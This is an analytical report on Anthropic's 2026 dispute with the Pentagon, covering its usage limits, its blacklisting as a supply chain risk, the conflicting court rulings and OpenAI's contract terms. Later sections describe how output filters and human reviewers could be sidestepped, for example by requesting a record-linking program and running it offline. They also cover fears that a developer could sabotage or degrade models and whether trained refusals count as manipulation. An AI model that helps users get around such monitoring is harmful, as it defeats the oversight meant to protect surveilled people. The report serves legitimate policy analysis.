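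As worded, the weapons limit forbids using Claude to replace the last human in an attack but allows it to help the humans who remain. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International described as an unlawful US attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have breached the company's limits.

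Those humans may be few. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). If those people worked ordinary eight-hour days, AI has cut the labour about a thousandfold. Sankar was promoting his company's product, so the figure may overstate the savings. But the comparison shows how an army could comply with Anthropic's limit and still remove nearly everyone who might have refused to take part in an unlawful attack.

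The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon denied planning to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the limits had not affected any government mission. If both were right, the limits had not hindered the military so far, and the two sides were fighting over who would decide about future uses.

Some evidence suggests that the dispute over surveillance was practical as well as a matter of principle. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal just as Hegseth announced the blacklisting. Axios' source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' locations, web browsing and financial information bought from data brokers. Current law probably permits this kind of work, which Amodei had singled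 out the day before. However, the source was anonymous, and the Pentagon may have wanted the right to do this work without planning to use Claude for it.

### How the threats worked

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon had the right to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had told Michael that he would respect such a decision and help with an orderly handover. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to go further by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoking the Defense Production Act.

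A supply chain risk designation excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. Under Section 3252, a 2011 law, the defence secretary can exclude a company from the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those that direct forces or process intelligence. The law defines the risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The secretary must first consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. But he does not have to give the company the advance notice and hearing that normally precede a long ban from government contracts. FASCSA, the other law the Pentagon used, is broader and can cover purchases by civilian agencies.

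The designation threatens a company's reputation as well as its sales, because customers may hear that the government considers it a potential saboteur. Anthropic said the government had never publicly applied the label to an American company before.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would have had the opposite effect. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. Wilfully disobeying is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Governments usually invoke the act to get goods faster from companies that already sell them, but Hegseth wanted to use it to get Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

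It is unclear whether the act allows this. Under the act's implementing regulations, a supplier can normally reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, or that an unrestricted Claude was a product it had never sold. The government could have answered that the act also lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence, and that deleting two contract terms does not create a new product.

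That answer would have been fairly strong for the copies of Claude the Pentagon already had, since only the contract restricted their use, but much weaker if the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to retrain the model to remove its refusals. The government never invoked the act, so no court decided the question.

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The two can be reconciled, because a military that depends on a single supplier has more to fear from that supplier than from one it can easily replace. Michael later said that relying on one model had been a mistake.

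The Pentagon threatened to take away either Anthropic's government business or its control over Claude, and the two threats are hard to reconcile. If officials had seriously feared sabotage, they would hardly have considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying its models. One official had told reporters that the Pentagon was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now". The threats are easier to understand as bargaining pressure, which the Pentagon hoped would make Anthropic give in to avoid both outcomes.

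### The orders and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 74 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

Hegseth posted at 5:14 p.m. that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced military suppliers to choose between their military business and using Claude, even for unrelated work such as answering customers' emails. Anthropic replied the same evening, in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that Hegseth had no legal power to impose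 such a ban and that a designation could affect only work on Pentagon contracts. A month later, a government lawyer conceded in court that this part of the post had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and, when asked, said he didn't know why Hegseth had written it.

The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI on the day of the two posts. Amodei and Michael nevertheless kept talking until the evening of 4 March, when Anthropic received two letters confirming the designation, one under each law. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced on 5 March that the designation was "effective immediately". That day, Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute.

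In his memo giving the Pentagon's reasons, Michael warned that Anthropic could poison a model's training data or let its performance degrade, though the company cannot alter a model after delivery. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, citing Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its supposed approval role, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and the question about Claude's use in active operations. Most of these are complaints about how Anthropic bargained. They could matter to security only if a supplier that argues in public is more likely to commit sabotage, and Michael gave no evidence of that. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal, but Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September.

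Also on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts. The 180 days ended around 1 September.

### What the Pentagon gave up

The military could not stop using Claude at once. Within hours of Trump's order, it reportedly used Claude in a major air attack on Iran. On 10 September, after the 180 days had run out, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, Vincent reported. He said that Palantir's Maven system had switched "months ago". In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

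Sankar told CBS on 11 October that the change had not affected operations. He said the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and let users building AI applications pick among them. Michael said military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

Both men had reasons to describe the switch favourably. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, and Palantir advertises the ease of changing models on its software. Neither published any comparison of the models' performance. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The models may account for little of that gap, since the official complained that GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.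 But in about seven months the Pentagon replaced a supplier it had called indispensable, so developers have less reason to hope that building the best model will protect their usage limits.

The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, is a partial exception because it kept using Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The agency apparently found the model too useful to give up at once, which suggests that a developer keeps some leverage where it has a capability its rivals lack. The officials who wanted Claude removed from Maven apparently tolerated its use at the agency.

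Other parts of the government wanted a reconciliation. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported on 3 September that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. The title refers to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The General Services Administration, which expanded its agreement with Anthropic in October, had ended it on the day of Trump's order.

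### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its agreement with the Pentagon, and the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using Claude. The State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services told staff that they would follow Trump's order. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that the company was on course to lose billions of dollars in potential revenue.

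Anthropic's own figures were similar but covered a longer period. Before the dispute, the company had expected recurring public-sector revenue of several hundred million dollars in 2026 and billions over the next five years. It told the court that most or all of this business could disappear.

The designation also hurt Anthropic's business with customers it did not legally affect. Within days, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the risks of working with it, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The investment firm 1789 Capital, which has ties to Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

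Some of Anthropic's competitors and their employees took its side. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the Pentagon's threats and said he mostly trusted Anthropic, but Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization", PBS reported. Thirty-seven people working on AI, including employees of rival companies, told the court that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly discussing the dangers of AI. This support may have helped Anthropic in court and in public, but its rivals still took over the Pentagon's work.

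The losses were small compared with the rest of Anthropic's business. In February 2026 the company reported annualised revenue of about $14 billion. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of that revenue, and expected public-sector revenue was a few per cent of it. On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, and its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February.

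A developer with enough private customers can evidently refuse a state's demands and still prosper. The share sale does not show that refusing cost Anthropic nothing, let alone that it was profitable, because nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the blacklisting. Demand for AI grew so fast in 2026 that it could have hidden a large loss. The California court had also blocked the widest measures in late March, before they could do their full damage.

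Hegseth's original threat would have hurt Anthropic far more if the government had been able to enforce it. Amazon and Google supply much of the computing power that Anthropic needs to train and run its models, and both do business with the US military. A ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Companies that depend on defence contracts are much less able to resist. The investment firm J2 Ventures said that ten of its companies that work with the Pentagon had stopped relying on Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They did so within about a week of Hegseth's post.

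## The two court cases over Anthropic's designation

Anthropic challenged its blacklisting in two courts, winning one case and losing the other. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public statements. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Both decisions can be in force at once because they concern different laws. But the judges drew opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence.

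### Why there were two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under Section 3252 and again under FASCSA, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) treats these as separate designations. Anthropic could contest the Section 3252 designation in an ordinary district court, and it used the same lawsuit to contest Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. FASCSA allows only the D.C. Circuit to review an exclusion. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the supplier has 60 days from the notice to file. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

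The two laws have similar definitions of a supply chain risk, but FASCSA's is broader:

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of any agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
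| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance | Required in advance, unless the matter is urgent |

The legal term "person" includes companies, so it clearly covers Anthropic. It was much less clear whether a developer could "manipulate" its own product by training it, and this question became central to the Washington case.

### The San Francisco rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks disputed measures while a case continues. She rejected the "Orwellian" idea that expressing disagreement could make an American company a potential saboteur, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). The government appealed a week later but did not seek an emergency suspension of her order. It then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to pause the appeal until the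 D.C. Circuit ruled, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* recounts.

Lin issued her 59-page final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had submitted its official record of the decision to designate Anthropic. She called the record "slim" because Michael's four-page memo contained all of the government's reasoning.

Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking further, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. It argued that a dispute over contract terms is business, not speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been publicly discussing how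 far a government should be able to use advanced AI.

Lin drew most of her evidence of motive from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael complained in his memo about the company's dealings with the press. Trump and Hegseth announced the measures the day after Amodei published his refusal. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public.

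The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. It maintained that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. Lin pointed to another filing, in which the government said the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing, and its refusal could not fully explain the designation. This argument is good but not conclusive, since the terms a supplier insists on may lead a customer to distrust that supplier.

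An email from Michael can also be read in more than one way. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". The email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, but it also suggests that the Pentagon cared more about the contract term than about Amodei's public statements. Lin interpreted this as officials quietly bargaining with Anthropic while publicly making an example of it.

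Lin also decided that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition. She read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, not a company's open insistence on particular terms, and cited a 2010 Senate report that described the danger as "counterfeit or malicious code". The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings are hard to inspect, so its only remaining ground was distrust of Anthropic. Lin reasoned that if distrust were enough, the secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

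Hegseth also skipped procedural steps. The law required him to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating with Anthropic, and he finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On 17 March Michael warned the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from model updates.

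Finally, Lin held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for contracts. With earlier notice, Anthropic could have explained that it cannot access a model after delivery, which would have resolved the main concern in the memo.

Although Anthropic won on other points, Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and repeated that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier.

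### The Washington rulings

On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they acknowledged the case raised difficult new questions. But they thought the balance of harms favoured the government. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

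The same judges heard arguments on 19 May and ruled on 25 September. Outside parties had filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Those supporting Anthropic included one from 149 former judges and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

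The majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. A supplier can therefore create a supply chain risk by deliberately limiting what its product does, even if it acts openly and for reasons it considers good.

FASCSA's wording gives this reading some support. "Maliciously" modifies only the introduction of unwanted functions, so Congress may not have meant to require malice for the other acts on the list. But courts often interpret a catch-all phrase in light of the items before it. Sabotage and malicious code are hostile acts, and alongside them "extract data" most naturally means theft. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The majority's reading is grammatically defensible, but under it the definition excludes little, because every supplier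 deliberately decides what its product will do.

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude. It disables some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and trains Claude to follow a constitution, a statement of principles that include privacy and political freedom. The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

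Lin had relied on the fact that Anthropic cannot alter a model it has already delivered. This mattered less to the majority, because the Pentagon would keep needing new versions and Anthropic would shape each one through training. Katsas had made a similar point at the May hearing, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

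Lin responded to the worry about future models by saying that the Pentagon tests every version and decides whether to deploy it. Testing protects the Pentagon against a model that refuses common military requests. It is less likely to reveal a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, so the majority's concern had some basis, but that concern applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

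The courts also described the question about Claude's use in a military operation differently. The majority called it a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred that use, and thought the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin treated it as only a comment that Anthropic never acted on, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Any uncertainty the Pentagon still had after that must have been about future operations.

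### Notice and free speech in Washington

Under FASCSA, an agency head may delay notice when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Anthropic received notice by email the day after Hegseth's determination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that this timing was constitutional because the Pentagon promptly gave its reasons and then let Anthropic contest them.

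Lin had found no urgency in the closely related Section 3252 designation, and noted that Anthropic learned the factual basis only after it sued. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from earlier in August about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court required the government to give advance notice unless it could show a particular need for haste. Such a need is hard to find in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had been negotiating with the company for months and gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The Pentagon could reply that the removal was slow only because Claude was so widely used, which made an early start more important.

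The majority rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin's finding was about different speech, namely Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position during the dispute.

Judge Karen Henderson's dissent concerned FASCSA's definition of a supply chain risk, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). Axios reported that in May she had told the court she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". If the definition requires malice, the Pentagon's case largely fails, because the Pentagon never identified a plan by Anthropic to sabotage anything. The majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was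 part of the secretary's job.

### What each ruling forbids

Neither Lin's court nor the D.C. Circuit has to follow the other's ruling. Lin's ruling bars federal agencies from carrying out Trump's order and sets aside both the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic. It does not stop the Pentagon or any other agency from lawfully ending a contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling places no restrictions on the government and leaves the FASCSA designation in place, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

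In practice, a company that makes radios for the army can use Claude to answer its commercial customers' emails but not to write software for the radios. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude. The Pentagon has little need for the Section 3252 designation as long as it has the other designation.

Some contractors may avoid Claude altogether. After the Washington ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that cannot easily separate its military work from the rest might find this the cheapest way to comply. Such decisions could produce part of the effect Hegseth sought through a ban he had no legal authority to impose.

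The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile than the statutory ones. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from one department's supply chain. Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. This explains some of the difference, but Lin also held that Anthropic would win under the more lenient test that applies when the government is a customer. She and the D.C. Circuit majority therefore disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and only a higher court could settle that for both cases.

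The government's appeal of Lin's ruling in California could bring the outcome there closer to the D.C. Circuit's. The Ninth Circuit had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, which it may find persuasive on speech and notice. It would still have to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, a question the D.C. Circuit did not need to answer under FASCSA.

### What the Washington reading means for other suppliers

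Because the majority's reading requires no bad motive, another developer might well meet the definition of a supply chain risk even if it accepted "any lawful use" and never criticised the Pentagon. Suppose this developer supplies a model trained to refuse some requests, and the model declines when an officer asks it to draft a plan for a lawful cyberattack. The developer chose the training that produced this refusal, and the refusal denies the officer a function of the product.

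This argument could be made against almost every leading model. Even the most compliant of the 24 models in *PowerBench* refused about 1% of requests. The reading could also cover ordinary software, such as an email system that blocks attachments its maker considers dangerous.

The developer in this example would have a better defence than Anthropic did. The majority relied on several facts together, including Anthropic's contractual limits and the dispute over a military operation, so a later court could decide that trained refusals alone are not enough. The agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. That finding would be hard to justify if the developer offered to supply a version without the refusal.

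But a developer that used that defence would lose its usage restriction. Hegseth's January memorandum covered only contract terms, whereas the Washington ruling also gives suppliers a reason to weaken their models' refusals, because the Pentagon has less evidence against a developer whose model declines fewer lawful requests. This matters especially for models that the military runs on its own computers, where trained refusals may be the developer's only remaining technical limit.

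The Pentagon is unlikely to exclude every developer whose model refuses something, since it would have no advanced AI left to buy. The greater danger is selective enforcement. If nearly all suppliers meet the definition, an agency head can choose one that has annoyed the government and cite refusals that its competitors' models share. The supplier could still allege retaliation, but it would have to persuade judges who may defer to the agency on security. FASCSA also does not require the repeated "pattern of conduct" that triggers penalties under NSPM-11, so a single dispute could be enough to exclude a supplier.

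Suppliers outside the AI industry have noticed the problem. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, called the decision troubling and warned that it increased uncertainty for contractors. A company that doesn't know which design choices might count as manipulation will probably avoid any that officials could dislike.

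### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's ruling and with precedent. Anthropic warned that other American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

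The conflict with Lin's ruling is probably the weaker reason for the full court to step in, since the two laws use different words. The breadth of the majority's definition is a better reason, because FASCSA sends every challenge of this kind to the D.C. Circuit. No other appeals court can adopt a narrower reading of the same provision in a later case, so a supplier that loses in the D.C. Circuit can appeal only to the Supreme Court.

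The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but the split vote and the importance of the question make one more likely than usual. No decision on the petition appears to have become public by early December. Even if the full court takes the case, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude in the meantime unless the judges grant the suspension they refused in April.

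## The contracts that OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

Anthropic's rivals agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on broader terms. xAI accepted "all lawful uses" on 23 February 2026, four days before the government blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the blacklisting, Google followed in late April, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies. OpenAI appears to be the only supplier to have published any of its contract. It says its terms protect the two limits Anthropic had fought for and a third against high-stakes automated decisions.

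### OpenAI's original terms

OpenAI released two paragraphs of the contract on 28 February. They begin by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements and many of the protocols, so these qualifications give OpenAI little to enforce.

The next sentence forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No statute specifically requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is therefore hard to name a weapon that this sentence ruled out when OpenAI signed. The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a human's approval under the same authorities.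 For example, it requires an official to approve a "social credit" score only if an existing rule already does.

The second paragraph requires intelligence work involving private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other existing authorities. The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". An agency that follows its own procedures could argue that its monitoring is constrained, however many people it covers. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the government ran several bulk collection programmes under the same authorities the contract cites.

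OpenAI said that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Laperruque inferred from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that the government did not consider all such surveillance illegal, since it would otherwise have had little reason to fight a ban on it. The two sides may be using the phrase differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" to mean searching its databases en masse, not building them.

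The original terms therefore added very little to the law. They mainly made some unlawful uses a breach of contract as well, which would entitle OpenAI to terminate the agreement.

### The amendment of 2 March

The published terms drew heavy criticism, and within three days OpenAI announced additions to them. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," Altman wrote, as quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026).

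Under the new language, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", a group that includes permanent residents but not most other immigrants. The Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including by buying or using commercial personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

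The clause on purchased data is surprising, because Axios' anonymous source had said such data was a sticking point in the final talks with Anthropic. Either the new wording left the Pentagon enough freedom, or officials objected more to Anthropic than to the limit. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Hegseth whether he had offered other companies language he had withheld from Anthropic (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

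Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card". Agencies that collect data on foreigners, knowing it will include some Americans, describe the Americans' data as incidental. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

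The exclusion of intelligence agencies may be the strongest part of the amendment, but the evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI quotes the contract's new surveillance clauses but only describes the exclusion in its own words. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful but asks whether an intelligence officer could get another part of the Pentagon to run a request for them. US Cyber Command has long shared its chief with the NSA, but the exclusion might not cover it because it is a military command. Poulson reports that OpenAI has had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command.

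### The files on a million residents

The amendment matters most for commercially available information. Suppose again that part of the Pentagon buys a year of location and browsing records on a million residents of one city and uses a model to combine them into a file on each person.

| Use of OpenAI's model | Original wording | Amended wording |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency links the records | Allowed if lawful | Needs a new agreement with OpenAI |
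| A military command links the records | Allowed if lawful | Forbidden on a natural reading |
| The command ranks the residents most likely to organise a protest | Forbidden only if the law forbids it | Forbidden on a natural reading |
| The command links a worldwide dataset that includes a million Americans | Allowed if lawful | Uncertain, since the command could call the Americans incidental |

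The revised terms are an improvement in the city's case. Almost everyone in the data lives in the United States, and the command asks for a file on each of them, so it could hardly claim that the monitoring was accidental. Under the original terms, whether the command could do this work depended on laws that probably permit it.

A government lawyer could still contest the natural reading. Agencies have long held that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching it afterwards. The amendment makes this argument harder because it also mentions the "use" of purchased data, but the published clauses and the laws they cite generally do not define "tracking" or "monitoring". Carson doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance to build dossiers on citizens with a language model.

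OpenAI has not published any clause on who settles such a disagreement. Altman told staff on 3 March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cited. OpenAI could terminate the agreement if it thought the Pentagon had breached it, but it would first have to learn about the files.

### Whether a change in the law would loosen the terms

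OpenAI says its terms would hold even if the government relaxed the rules, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text supports this for only one document, Directive 3000.09, which it cites by its date, 25 January 2023. The contract requires the Pentagon to test autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under that directive, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that the testing requirement would still apply if the directive were later weakened.

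The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies where "Department policy requires human control", but no similar wording ties it to the policy in force on a particular date. Even tying it to the 2023 directive would help very little, since that directive doesn't require human control.

The years attached to the statutes are part of their names. If "FISA Act of 1978" meant the law as it stood in 1978, the contract would leave out section 702, which Congress added thirty years later. A contract tied to the law as it stood when OpenAI signed in February 2026 would also exclude later improvements, such as the stronger protection the Supreme Court gave phone location records that June.

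The opening permission is a bigger problem. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), a legal analysis published by the research company Answer.AI, argues that "lawful purposes" refers to the law when a party performs the contract, not when it signs, citing several legal doctrines and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company had meant the law at signing, but Astral Codex Ten and an expert it consulted considered that reading highly unusual. Parties can specify that the law at signing applies, but the published extracts contain no general clause of that kind.

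The March amendment is stronger because it describes forbidden conduct. If Congress expressly allowed the military to monitor Americans through purchased data, the contract would still ban "deliberate tracking." The Pentagon could argue that the limit begins with "consistent with applicable laws" and so changes when those laws change. It could also demand new terms, as it did with Anthropic.

### Cloud, filters and cleared staff

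OpenAI relies on more than the contract to enforce its limits. It argues that supplying its models only through the cloud, running its own safety stack and using its own security-cleared staff make those limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's were.

It also says that cloud-only supply rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the weapon itself. A drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio does need a model on board. But Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in a data centre can steer a drone over a communications link, as a human pilot does. Cloud supply does let OpenAI withdraw a model or change its filters, if the contract allows this and OpenAI's staff can access the system.

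The filters can check what users type and what the model answers. If a military command pasted in residents' phone identifiers and asked who lives where each phone is kept overnight, the American coordinates alone could trigger a classifier. The classifier would have more trouble detecting whether the command bought the records or had a warrant for them. The command could also ask the model for a program that links two tables of records, then run it on its own computers. OpenAI's filters would receive an ordinary coding request and none of the residents' data.

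People would have to investigate whatever the filters flagged. By May, 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had sent "tens of millions" of prompts through GenAI.mil in five months, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Even 20 million would be more than 130,000 a day, and a small team could read very few of them. GenAI.mil is only a partial guide to traffic on classified networks.

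A version of OpenAI's contract dated 27 February also provides for the cleared engineers to help government staff install and use the system, including at combatant commands, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. An engineer doing this work might notice a forbidden use, but secrecy rules could prevent them from describing it to colleagues without clearances. The expert whom Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive work.

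The same version has a section called "System Oversight", which might show what OpenAI's staff can see and stop, but the government redacted all of it. Outsiders have misjudged such arrangements before. In March, *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, said that the classifiers around Claude Gov could refuse requests outright, but the district court later found that Claude Gov's monitor could not intervene.

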